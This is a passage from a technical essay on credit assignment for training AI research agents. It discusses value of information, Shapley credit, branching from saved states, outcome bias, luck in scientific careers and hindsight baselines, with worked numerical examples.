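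The effort a decision takes matters only through its consequences. A six-week control experiment that gave the same answer as a two-week one would deserve less credit because it would leave less time for other work. A decision also doesn't deserve credit just for sounding sensible. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the reviewers found both agents' initial hypotheses reasonable but still rejected both papers.

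### A control experiment that kills the lead

In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, 500 run the control. Of these, 250 have a real lead, and 20 of those succeed. The control shows that the other 250 leads are false, and 10 of those projects succeed after switching direction. Of the 500 projects that skip the control, 20 succeed, all with real leads.

Running the control therefore produces 10 extra successes, all among the 250 projects where it shows that the lead is false. It raises the chance of success in those projects from zero to 4% and changes nothing when the lead is real. However, 240 of the 250 projects (96%) still fail, compared with 92% of the projects where the control confirms the lead. Someone who looked only at these failure rates might wrongly conclude that the control was worthwhile only when it gave a positive result.

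Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information. It is the expected result of choosing after seeing the evidence $x$, minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[G \mid x, a]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[G \mid a]$$

Suppose abandoning the lead untested would also succeed 4% of the time. Without the control, the team then has a 4% chance of success whichever option it chooses. With the control, its chance is 8% half the time and 4% the other half, an average of 6%, so the information is worth two percentage points. An experiment has value in this sense only if some possible result would change what the team does next.

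A training method that scores each step by the change in value would be correct on average but wrong in most individual cases. If the starting value is 5%, a control that confirms the lead scores +3 points, and one that rules it out scores −1, the same as skipping the control. The control's two scores average to the correct advantage of +1, but the control helps only in the projects where it rules out the lead, and there it scores no better than skipping it. Hindsight baselines try to remove this kind of noise by taking later information about the lead into account.

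Zhang separates three situations that can look alike afterwards: the agent had enough information and chose badly, the agent lacked information that no available action could have supplied, or the agent was right to seek information but the result was unfavorable. According to Zhang, most current methods don't distinguish between them.

### Two experiments that would find the same bug

Suppose a project's data processing has a bug. The project has an 8% chance of success if the team finds the bug and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The team runs two experiments, A and B, either of which would expose the bug.

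Leave-one-out credit measures how much is lost when a single step is removed. Without A, B would still have found the bug, so A's credit is 8% − 8% = 0, and so is B's. Yet removing both would lower the chance of success by six percentage points. Leave-one-out gives too much credit when two steps are both essential. If a project needs both a good dataset and a sound analysis to have any chance, each receives credit for the full 8%, so the credits add up to twice the actual benefit.

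Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid both problems. They add the steps one by one in every possible order and average what each step contributes when it arrives. For a set $N$ of $n$ steps, where $v(S)$ is the expected result with only the steps in $S$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Experiment A contributes six points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets the average, three points, and so does B. Averaging over the possible orders is the only method that satisfies four fairness conditions. The credits add up to the total benefit, steps that contribute equally get equal credit, and a step that never contributes gets none. The fourth condition is additivity: if the result is the sum of two scores, a step's credit is the sum of its credits for each score.

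Exact Shapley values need results for all $2^n$ combinations of steps. For 12 decisions that is 4,096 combinations, and trying each one once would take 2,048 years of project time. Many of the combinations would also be meaningless, such as an analysis of an experiment that nobody ran. Zhang describes SCAR, which estimates Shapley values for segments of a reasoning chain from a sample of combinations. Leave-one-out credit needs far fewer combinations than exact Shapley values. SPRO, which deletes one reasoning step at a time and measures the fall in the probability of a correct answer, reportedly made training 3.4 times as efficient as group-relative training. Leaving out a research decision would take much longer than deleting a line of reasoning, because someone would have to repeat the rest of the project without it.

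For training an agent, the order in which the decisions actually happened matters more than fairness. Suppose the team runs A first, and would run B later with probability $q$ if A had not already found the bug. The credit for A is then

$$8 - \big(8q + 2(1-q)\big) = 6(1-q)$$

points. If B was certain to follow, A deserves nothing for finding the bug, apart from any benefit of finding it sooner. If B was only 50% likely, A deserves three points. Once A has exposed the bug, B deserves nothing and wastes time. Shapley values would still give B three points, which is a reasonable way to divide a prize between two laboratories but would train an agent to repeat experiments whose answers it already has.

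The credit for A also changes as the policy changes. An agent that always runs both experiments would learn to run B less often, which would make A more valuable. A trainer who calculated the credits once and kept using them could teach the agent to drop both experiments.

### A necessary step that everyone takes

Many machine-learning projects need a test set, a portion of the data that nobody uses until the final check. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of success with a test set and no chance without one, and the current policy sets one aside 999 times in 1,000. The step deserves credit for five percentage points when compared with leaving it out, but only 0.005 points when compared with the policy's average result, because the policy would almost certainly have done it anyway.

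Both figures are correct, but training should use the smaller one because the policy has almost nothing left to learn about this step. Omitting the test set has an advantage of about −5 points, so a policy that began to skip the step would receive a strong correction each time. Like any other correction, this one is hard to detect in a single project, because 95% of the projects that set aside a test set also fail.

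The larger figure is useful to someone writing a protocol or training a new researcher who might not know the step. But if an award committee used it, most of the credit for any discovery would go to routine competence, because many steps are each necessary for success and each could get credit for the whole result.

### What a written record can establish

Assigning credit to a decision means comparing something that happened with something that did not, so the record of a single project cannot contain the full comparison. Zhang gives two results on when the comparison is still possible.

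Suppose a trainer restores a project to exactly the state it was in before a decision, then runs one copy with the action and one with the alternative, keeping the later policy, deadline and scoring the same. Each copy's result is a fair sample of what follows from its action, so the average difference over many such pairs, with states drawn from a stated distribution, is an unbiased estimate of the credit. Giving both copies the same random seeds can reduce the noise without changing the expected difference.

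The unfavourable result is that without restoration, the text of the record may not show even whether a decision helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that fits a laboratory easily. Half of all samples are cloudy and half are clear. The researcher can see which is which but never writes it down. The researcher runs a control on every cloudy sample and skips it on every clear one, and every project succeeds. The notebook shows that half the projects ran the control and that all of them succeeded. Two quite different worlds would produce that notebook:

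| Sample | What the researcher did | Result | The other choice in world 1 | The other choice in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | Ran the control | Success | Skipping fails | Skipping succeeds |
| Clear | Skipped the control | Success | Running it succeeds | Running it fails |

In world 1, cloudy samples are contaminated and only the control reveals it, so always running the control raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. In world 2, contamination is harmless, but the control uses up too much of a clear sample, so always running it would lower the success rate from 100% to 50%. The credit for the control is +50 points in world 1 and −50 in world 2, and no amount of data from these notebooks could distinguish the two worlds. Recording cloudiness wouldn't be enough either, because the researcher never skipped the control on a cloudy sample.

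This problem is worse for human notebooks than for complete agent logs. A language-model agent's actions depend only on the text it receives and on random token sampling, which is unrelated to the state of the sample. If the trainer stores all of that text, hidden facts make the comparison noisier but do not bias it, provided that the agent sometimes takes each action. But no two long projects produce the same text, so the comparison has to use a coarser description of each situation, and anything that description omits can bias the result, as the cloudy sample did.

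Zhang ranks evidence about credit by its source. The strongest comes from restored states, followed by records with defensible assumptions about what they omit, then a model's estimate of what would have happened, and finally plain predictions. The weaker kinds can still be useful for training, as long as nobody mistakes them for measurements of cause and effect.

### Branching from a saved state

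Restoring a state is easiest when the state is just text. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this fact to measure credit in maths problems, adapting an idea from a 2015 reinforcement learning method that few environments could support. At each step of a solution, they gave the model the text so far, let it finish the problem $K$ times, and took the average result as the value of that point:

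$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k \qquad\qquad \hat{A}(s_t, a_t) = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

With nine continuations per step, each round of training took up to five times as long as with a conventional critic. But a 1.1-billion-parameter model matched the conventional method's best accuracy in a third of the total time, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in about two-thirds. Most steps turned out to have little or no effect on the chance of solving the problem.

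Subtracting the value of one state from the value of the next isolates the effect of the action only if the action completely determines the next state, as it does in text generation. When the same experiment could either succeed or fail, the difference also includes luck.

Agents that use tools change files and run programs, so the trainer has to restore more than text. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, saved the agent's software environment at selected points, ran $K$ continuations from each, and compared each continuation's return with the average of the others:

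$$\hat{A}_k = G_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} G_j$$

If one of four branches succeeds, its first action scores +1 and the first actions in the other three score −1/3. He et al. prove that this estimate is unbiased if a restored environment behaves just like the original. With roughly the same number of final results, their method solved 29.8% of a set of real software problems, compared with 24.0% for group-relative training. Saving the environment took about two seconds, while a full attempt took about three minutes.

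Branching also reduces noise because the branches share everything that happened before the split. He and colleagues show that the fraction of noise removed equals the variance of the value at the branching point divided by the total variance of the return. They observed a reduction of about half. The gain would be much smaller in the six-month project, because when success is rare, most of the uncertainty remains even after a good start. Suppose half the projects reach the third decision with an 8% chance of success and the other half with a 2% chance. Branching there would remove 0.0009 of a total variance of 0.0475, or about 2%.

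Later methods differ mainly in where they branch and how they combine the results. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares each attempt both with attempts that share its beginning and with attempts from other trees, because a single tree may contain too few attempts for a reliable average. A method by He and colleagues branches where the policy is least certain. On a simulated shopping site, it had a 67.8% success rate, compared with 64.5% for branching at random points and 60.8% for branching where the policy was most certain. When the policy is confident, the branches are nearly identical, as when every attempt sets aside a test set. But an agent can be confident and wrong. If it is sure that six failed approaches prove a seventh impossible, branching by uncertainty will rarely test that decision.

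*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied branching to coding tasks in which one attempt can take hours. The disk and the agent's context were saved after every turn. When attempts failed, the same model read the test results, chose which saved turn to return to, and wrote a new first step from there. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 84.3% of the problems in one benchmark, compared with 74.5% after group-relative training, and each training step took about 40% less time.

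Much of SPROUT's benefit comes from finding successes, which is different from measuring credit. In a test with GPT-5.6 Luna on another benchmark, branching solved 85.8% of tasks with the suggested first steps and 49.6% without them. A branch that starts from a hint about what went wrong shows that recovery was possible, but not how often the agent would have recovered unaided, so it can't provide the unbiased comparison that He and colleagues' method aims for.

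### How exact a restoration has to be

Restoring only part of a state can be misleading. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that some widely used coding agents reset their files with version-control software but lose the programs that were running. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by forbidding background processes, so everything that persists between turns is on disk. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes saving running programs as well, including a browser's memory. It cautions that passing its checks does not prove that two states are equivalent when outside services or delayed events are involved.

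Even text doesn't quite capture a language model's complete state, because small rounding differences can leave the model in a slightly different internal state when it rereads its output than when it wrote it. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested whether this matters by replacing single tokens in solutions to grade-school maths problems and classifying each credit estimate as positive, negative or zero. Exactly repeating the measurement from the model's stored internal state changed the classification of 9% to 23% of the estimates. Having the model reread the text changed it 14 to 28 percentage points more often.

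Most of the changes were to or from zero, with complete reversals in at most 6.2% of cases, and the errors averaged out to about zero. Training that averages over many branches should therefore be largely safe, but a study that uses a handful of branches to pick out the few "critical" tokens would pick a noticeably different set each time. Matteson also found that the differences disappeared with software designed to give the same numerical results however it groups its calculations.

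### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

When separate attempts happen to reach the same state, the trainer can compare their next actions without running extra branches. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called GiGPO that does this. It finds every visit to the same state across a group of attempts, scores each action against the average return from that state, and adds this step-level score to the usual score for the whole attempt. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 77.6% to about 90% on simulated household tasks and from 66.1% to as much as 75.2% on the shopping site. The extra calculation took about half a second in a six-minute round of training.

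GiGPO suits these environments because agents often revisit the same room or web page. More than 65% of the states in the household tasks occurred more than once. If no state had recurred, GiGPO would have been identical to group-relative training.

Discounting also affects how much credit a decision gets. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent opens the wrong product, returns to the search results, opens the right one and succeeds. Both choices lead to the same final success, and the wrong one scores lower only because it came earlier, so its reward is discounted more. That is sensible when opening the wrong product taught the agent nothing, but in research the same rule would give less credit to an early experiment that ruled out a false lead.

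GiGPO also scores each visit only by what happened later in the same attempt. Suppose one attempt takes a promising action, reaches a half-finished state and fails, while another reaches that same state by a different route and succeeds. GiGPO treats the promising action as leading to failure. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, merge all the attempts into one map of states and calculate a consistent set of values for it:

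$$V(s) = \beta \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \sum_x P(x \mid s, a)\, V(x)$$

Here $\mu$ and $P$ are the observed frequencies of actions and of the states that follow them, $\beta$ is a discount factor, and $V$ is 1 at success and 0 at failure. Without the discount, the half-finished state and the action that led to it are each worth 0.5. An action's credit is its value minus the value of the state where the agent took it. Assigning credit this way beat the best competing method by 5.6 percentage points on the household tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

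Research projects rarely return to exactly the same state. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead, which would produce more comparisons. But two projects that look alike in a summary may differ in whatever made one team run the control and the other skip it. The comparison would then have the same flaw as the laboratory notebooks.

### The cost for a six-month project

At the third decision, the team has finished two of its 12 investigations, so each branch takes five months instead of six. Branching there reduces the project time needed to establish the value of the control from the 1,860 years calculated earlier to 1,550. Later branches take less time, but they can test only later decisions.

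A trainer could instead branch at random points. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a budget rule. A branch from a random point uses about half the budget of a full attempt, so $M$ attempts with $N$ branches each use as much as $M(1 + N/2)$ full attempts. The budget for 20 six-month projects would cover five projects with six branches each and produce 35 final results. If those results were independent, the chance that all of them failed would drop from 36% to 17%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the seven results from each project share a beginning.

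Branching can also add calendar time. Liu and colleagues found that eight successive rounds with one branch each solved 91.2% of their tasks, compared with 76.1% for eight branches in a single round, because each new attempt could use information from the last failure. For six-month projects, eight rounds averaging three months each would add two years.

Restoring a research project exactly also fixes facts that the agent doesn't know, such as whether its lead is real. If the lead is false in the saved project, it is false in every branch and the control is worth four points, but if the lead is real, the control is worth nothing. No single saved project would give the two-point figure, which is an average over projects that looked the same to the agent when it made the decision. With a false lead, about 190 branches for each option would be enough to detect the benefit, but they would take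 nearly 160 years of project time. To judge the decision by what the agent knew, the trainer would need saved states from many projects, some with real leads and some with false ones.

Laboratory projects can't go back in this way. The control may have used the last of a tissue sample, and cell cultures change as they age. Months later, a competitor may have published the result or a supplier may have changed a reagent. People who have learned that a lead is false can't repeat the project as though they still believed it. With an AI agent, a trainer can delete everything the agent read after the branching point, but this works only if the knowledge hasn't reached the agent by another route, such as a shared notebook or further training on the project's results.

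Research done entirely on computers is the most promising case. Nine continuations from the midpoint of one of Kirgis and colleagues' six-day projects would take 27 days of agent time, or three days in parallel. They would cost up to $13,500 at the full model budget, plus computing hardware. Experts would then have to review nine papers to obtain one value estimate, and at a 5% acceptance rate they would have a 63% chance of rejecting all nine.

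## Telling a sound decision from a lucky one

Branching takes too many resources in most long projects, so a trainer usually has to judge a decision from the one result that followed it. Part of that result is luck, meaning it comes from facts the decision-maker neither knew nor influenced. In the six-month project, whether the lead is real is luck, because the team doesn't know at the third decision and can't change it.

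Luck affects the result much more than the decision does. In the running example, the choice about the control accounts for about 0.2% of the variance in results, and whether the lead is true accounts for about 2%. Almost all the rest comes from events in the remaining months.

Measurement noise is a separate problem, because it enters only when someone scores a finished result. If two panels of reviewers would disagree about the same paper, a trainer can reduce the noise by averaging more reviews, but this doesn't change whether the lead behind the paper was real. Sparse reward is also different from luck. A policy might solve a logic puzzle only 5% of the time because it reasons badly, even though the puzzle contains all the information it needs. Its reward is sparse, but its failures aren't bad luck. The result of a bet on a coin toss is entirely luck, even though the bet wins half the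 time and so its reward isn't sparse.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore luck when they judge a decision, even when they know they should. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by describing decisions to people along with the odds and the result. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

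Twenty students rated 15 such decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too. The original sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, found the effect again.

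The students might have suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than they did. Baron and Hershey therefore repeated the test with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the stated odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 scored 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. The result of the rejected option also affected the score. Taking the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

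In the last experiment, the bias led students to favour the worse decision-maker. In a questionnaire, 111 students imagined a partner choosing between an ordinary deck of cards, half red and half black, and a mystery deck of unknown proportions. A red card would win the student and the partner $20 each. In some versions, the partner drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. Yet when the partner won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the partner lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

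Results are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can learn something from the outcome. Someone who faces a series of similar decisions can also use the results to revise their estimate of the odds. Reinforcement learning does this, and over thousands of projects the results do show that the control helps. But the update after any one project judges the decision by its outcome, as the students' ratings did, which is why 94% of the projects that ran the control ended with an update against it. Averaging over enough projects corrects this flaw, but it can't help when a person, or a model writing lessons for later use, draws a conclusion from a single failure.

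### Chance in scientific careers

Studies of scientific careers give some idea of how much chance affects research. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, 2016) examined 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence, a finding they call the random-impact rule. Physicists tended to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but the timing looked the same when the researchers shuffled the citation counts within each career, so it came from how many papers people published at each stage.

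Pure chance didn't fit the data, however, because some physicists were cited consistently more than others. Sinatra and colleagues proposed the Q-model, in which the impact of paper $\alpha$ by scientist $i$ is

$$c_{i\alpha} = Q_i\, p_\alpha$$

where $Q_i$ stays fixed for the scientist's whole career and $p_\alpha$ is a random draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of $p$ was 0.93 and the variance of $Q$ was 0.21, so differences between scientists accounted for less than a fifth of the total. A scientist one standard deviation above average in $Q$ would get about 1.6 times as many citations from the same project. A project one standard deviation above average in $p$ would get about 2.6 times as many. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the same model to other creative careers and called $p$ a "luck factor".

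Calling $p$ "luck" overstates the role of luck, because $p$ in the Q-model covers everything that varies between one person's papers, including how well the person chose each project. A physicist who picked a good question one year and a hopeless one the next would appear to have had good luck followed by bad. The variance of $p$ also includes measurement noise, since citations are an imperfect score. It is therefore better to treat four-fifths as a rough upper limit on the role of luck from one project to the next.

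Later studies found patterns that independent random draws would not produce. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes periods when a person's best works come close together. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found similar clustering among the three most-cited papers of Nobel laureates. A streak could begin with a lucky discovery, but it could also come from a good decision about what to work on, which leads to several successful papers.

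Incentives also affect when researchers produce their most-cited work. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 faculty members at US universities for the five years before and after tenure, when they gained a permanent job. Their most-cited papers tended to come before tenure, while comparison groups outside the tenure system followed the random-impact rule. After tenure, the faculty did more novel work and produced fewer highly cited papers. Some of what looks like chance in a career may therefore reflect changes in how much risk people choose to take.

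Age may matter too. Irving, in *Younger Scientists Are More Innovative, Study Finds*, describes an analysis in which biomedical scientists' impact fell by one-half to two-thirds over their careers. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and found that they became less likely to produce highly disruptive papers as they aged, although generalists stayed ahead of specialists throughout. Disruption and citations are different measures, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the random-impact rule.

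What $Q$ measures is unclear. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect a scientist's education or institution instead of ability, and that their sample leaves out people who quit research early. Simkin (2020) argues in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* that $Q$ has more to do with marketing. Simkin estimates that the 25 physicists with the highest $Q$ included only 5 of the sample's 25 Nobel laureates, a correlation of 0.19. But a random selection of 25 would include a laureate only about one time in five, so $Q$ does carry information about who wins. Prizes are also an imperfect measure of quality, for much the same reasons as citations.

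The most recent test covers open-source software and measures impact by how many other packages come to depend on a person's code. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, found that the timing of 12,270 contributors' biggest hits was close to random, with a slight lean towards early work. A stable personal factor explained about a quarter of the variance in impact. They could not settle how much of people's continued success came from this factor rather than from temporary momentum, since its estimated share ranged from 18% to 100% depending on the data and the method. They also warn against interpreting the factor as skill, because it includes visibility and position on the platform.

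This suggests that we can learn little about a person from one great success, and more from a long record. Sinatra and colleagues could estimate $Q$ to within 10% from about 20 papers, but citation counts contain much more information than a pass or a fail. Over 20 six-month projects, a team that always ran the control would expect 1.2 successes and a team that never did would expect 0.8, a difference too small to tell the teams apart by their records.

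### Subtracting luck in hindsight

Some luck can be identified only after the fact. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, a child who plays badly in a football match with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. As far as Alice knew before the match, her team had an even chance, so the win looks impressive and ordinary training would reinforce all her mistakes. Once the expectation accounts for Megan's skill, the win is unremarkable and should change Alice's play very little.

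A hindsight baseline makes this comparison. It uses information from after the decision that the decision didn't affect. In the six-month project, it can use whether the lead is real, because running the control reveals this but doesn't change it. Under the current policy, projects succeed 8% of the time when the lead is real and 2% of the time when it is false. The hindsight baseline is therefore 8% or 2%, depending on the lead, while the ordinary baseline is always 5%. The table gives the credit for each choice in percentage points.

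| Choice and baseline | Lead is real | Lead is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the control, ordinary baseline | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Run the control, hindsight baseline | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Skip the control, ordinary baseline | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| Skip the control, hindsight baseline | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Both baselines give the right average, but only the hindsight baseline assigns the credit to the projects in which the control kept the team from following a false lead.

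Mesnard and colleagues prove when this is safe. Let $\Phi_t$ be any summary of the trajectory, including what happened after decision $t$, and let $V(o_t, \Phi_t)$ be the expected return given both the observation and the summary. The summary must satisfy

$$P(a_t \mid o_t, \Phi_t) = \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

which means that someone who read the summary could guess the action no better than someone who saw only $o_t$. If this independence condition holds, then without discounting,

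$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G_1] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\,\big(G_t - V(o_t, \Phi_t)\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - V(o_t, \Phi_t))^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - V(o_t))^2\big]$$

The first line means that subtracting the baseline adds no bias to the updates, because under the independence condition the gradient term averages to zero for any given observation and summary. The second line means that the credit is no noisier than with an ordinary baseline, because a prediction based on more information cannot have a larger average squared error.

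The improvement can be small. In the six-month project, taking into account whether the lead is true lowers the variance of the credit by only about 2%, so the trainer would need to average about 465 projects, instead of 475, before the signal was as large as the noise. Most of the luck comes from other things, such as whether the remaining experiments work.

A baseline that accounted for this later luck would do much better. Suppose the trainer knew, for every project, whether it would succeed with the control and whether it would succeed without it. If a real lead gives the same result either way, the two outcomes would match in 98% of projects, and the choice would score zero. In the other 2%, the lead is false, the new direction works, and only a team that runs the control succeeds, so running it would score +0.5 and skipping it −0.5. Every nonzero update would favour the control, and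 about 49 projects would be enough.

That later luck includes some of the agent's own behaviour. Mesnard and colleagues treat future actions as chance when they score an earlier one. For example, a careless mistake the agent happens to make in month five counts as bad luck in scoring the control from month two, but it should still count against the decision that caused it.

Group-relative training already removes some luck in this way. If 20 attempts start with the same lead, the lead is either real or false for all of them, so the group's average is an estimate of 8% or 2% instead of 5%. The estimate is very rough with so few successes, and the average can't correct for luck that differs between attempts.

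### Learning what to subtract

In the running example, the fact that belongs in the baseline is obvious. Mesnard and colleagues wanted a method that could find such facts automatically. They train one neural network to compute the summary $\Phi_t$ from the whole trajectory, a second to predict the return from $\Phi_t$, and a third to predict the agent's action from $\Phi_t$. The training objective favours summaries that help predict the return, and penalises those that let the third network predict the action better than the policy's own probabilities would allow.

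The penalty is essential because if the summary reveals the action, the baseline can absorb the action's effect on the return, and the credit shrinks towards zero. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, because the agent is trained as though everything were chance. In a simple game with random noise added to the reward, weakening the penalty made performance much worse. Their method worked under heavy noise where ordinary training failed, but did slightly worse than ordinary training when there was hardly any noise. The summary was never perfectly independent of the action, so some of the credit the agent had earned was attributed to luck.

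They also describe a version that doesn't need independence. It corrects the bias by multiplying the baseline by $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)/P(a_t \mid o_t, \Phi_t)$. However, this ratio can add noise, and the correction fails if the summary rules out any action that the policy might have taken.

A second test had a structure closer to a research project. The agent could pick up a key in the first room, which brought no immediate reward. It then collected ten apples in a second room, and finally earned a reward of 1 if it had the key to open a door. In the noisy version, the apples in an episode were either all worth 1 or all worth 10, at random. An agent that collected all ten got 10 or 100 from apples, and the ordinary baseline was 55.

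| Credit for the first room | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door, ordinary baseline | +46 | −44 |
| No key, ordinary baseline | +45 | −45 |
| Key and door, hindsight baseline | +1 | +1 |
| No key, hindsight baseline | 0 | 0 |

The key is always worth exactly 1, but with the ordinary baseline, swings of 90 obscure that difference. Ordinary training needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the hindsight method learned much faster. Both methods solved the task when every apple was worth 1.

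In the last test, several tasks overlapped within one episode. The agent chose between two coloured boxes in one room, moved on to other tasks, and received the reward for its choice in a later room. The reward for a correct choice ranged from 2 to 100 depending on the task, so the large rewards hid the small ones. With the hindsight method, the agent learned all the tasks within 500 million steps, while with ordinary training it still hadn't learned the low-reward tasks after 2 billion.

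This resembles a laboratory with several projects, where the success of one shouldn't affect the credit for decisions in another. But the experiments used small simulated worlds where an episode takes moments, and the networks needed a huge number of episodes to learn what counted as luck. A trainer with a few hundred research projects would probably have to choose the facts for the baseline by hand, and would have to be right that the agent's decision didn't affect them.

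### The luck that remains

A hindsight baseline removes only some of the luck, even when the trainer knows all the relevant facts. Suppose a team can test one of two independent hypotheses, A with a 20% chance of being true or B with a 5% chance. The project succeeds if the team picks a true hypothesis, and the current policy picks each one half the time. The ordinary baseline is 0.125, the average of the two success rates. If the trainer later learns whether each hypothesis was true, the hindsight baseline is 1 when both are true, 0.5 when only one is, and 0 when neither is.

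| Which hypotheses are true | Probability | Credit for A, ordinary baseline | Credit for A, hindsight baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | +0.875 | 0 |
| Only A | 19% | +0.875 | +0.5 |
| Only B | 4% | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Neither | 76% | −0.125 | 0 |

The average credit for choosing A is +0.075 with either baseline, but the hindsight baseline cuts the variance from 0.16 to 0.052. Most of the improvement comes from projects where only A was true, where choosing A now scores +0.5 instead of +0.875. Projects where neither was true would have failed whatever the team chose, so choosing A now scores zero instead of a small penalty.

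But when only B is true, choosing A scores −0.5, a heavier penalty than the ordinary baseline gives, even though A was four times as likely to be right. Similarly, people in the roulette experiment marked down a sensible choice because the rejected gamble would have paid more. The hindsight baseline removes the luck that affects both options equally, but not the luck that decides which one turns out better.

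The trainer could score the decision purely on what the team knew at the time by comparing A's 20% chance with the average of 12.5% and giving +0.075 whatever happened afterwards. This removes all the luck from the credit, but it requires good probability estimates, which would have to come from many similar decisions or from someone's judgement. An error in them would carry over into the credit for every project.

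### What a failed project leaves unknown

The trainer also has to find out whether B was true, and a team that tested A and failed usually won't know. Baron and Hershey used gambles to study rejected options partly because, in medicine, people don't usually learn what the other treatment would have done. But in the test with coloured boxes, the later room showed the agent which box had been right. Research seldom provides such an answer. When Kirgis and colleagues' data-drift agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, its records couldn't show whether any of them would have worked with a fuller test. Projects on questions that other researchers have already answered are an exception, because the published answer shows at least one route that worked.

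The project's own findings are not a safe substitute, because they show whether the team tested A or B. Even a summary limited to whether the tested hypothesis was false breaks the independence condition, because false results are more common among teams that chose B. That summary also predicts perfectly whether the project fails, so the baseline would equal the return in every project and both choices would always score zero.

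The same problem affects the control experiment. Only the teams that ran it have a record of whether the lead was real. To use this information in a baseline, the trainer would also have to check the lead in the other projects, for instance by running the control after they finished. Doing this for the 500 projects that skipped the control would take 1,000 weeks, which would add about 4% to the total project time and reduce the noise by only 2%.

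The facts that would help most take much more work to obtain. To learn whether the new direction would have worked in a project that never tried it, someone would have to try it, which would take most of another project. Even then, the second attempt would share only the luck that comes from fixed facts, such as whether a compound binds to its target. Equipment failures, competitors' results and the agent's later choices would all be different.

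## Estimating how a half-finished project will turn out

A trainer who can't rerun a project can still predict how it will end, and score each decision by how much it changes the prediction. A critic makes these predictions by estimating the value at each point. In language-model training, the critic is usually a second language model that outputs a number instead of text.

### Learning from the result or from the next prediction

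The simplest way to train a critic is to wait for each project to end and use its return as the target for every point along the way. If $V_\phi$ is the critic and $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, training minimises the average of

$$\big(V_\phi(o_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

over many points from many projects. These are Monte Carlo targets. With an outcome reward, every point in a successful project gets a target of 1 and every point in a failed one gets 0. The targets are crude, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the success rate among projects that looked the same at that point, which is exactly the value.

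Temporal-difference learning uses the critic's own next prediction as the target. The gap between that target and the current prediction is the temporal-difference residual,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(o_{t+1}) - V_\phi(o_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the value after the end of the project is zero. Without discounting, and with no reward before the end, each residual is the change in the predicted chance of success. The last residual is the final reward minus the last prediction.

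In the six-month project, the next prediction is a much less noisy target than the result. Suppose the critic already predicts the chance of success accurately, at 8% after the control confirms the lead and 4% after the control rules it out or the team skips the control. The result of a project that ran the control is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.0564. Its temporal-difference target is 0.08 or 0.04, with a variance of 0.0004. By the sample-size formula used earlier, about eight projects per arm would be enough to detect the benefit of the control, instead of 1,860. Each would take only two weeks, because the target is available as soon as the control finishes.

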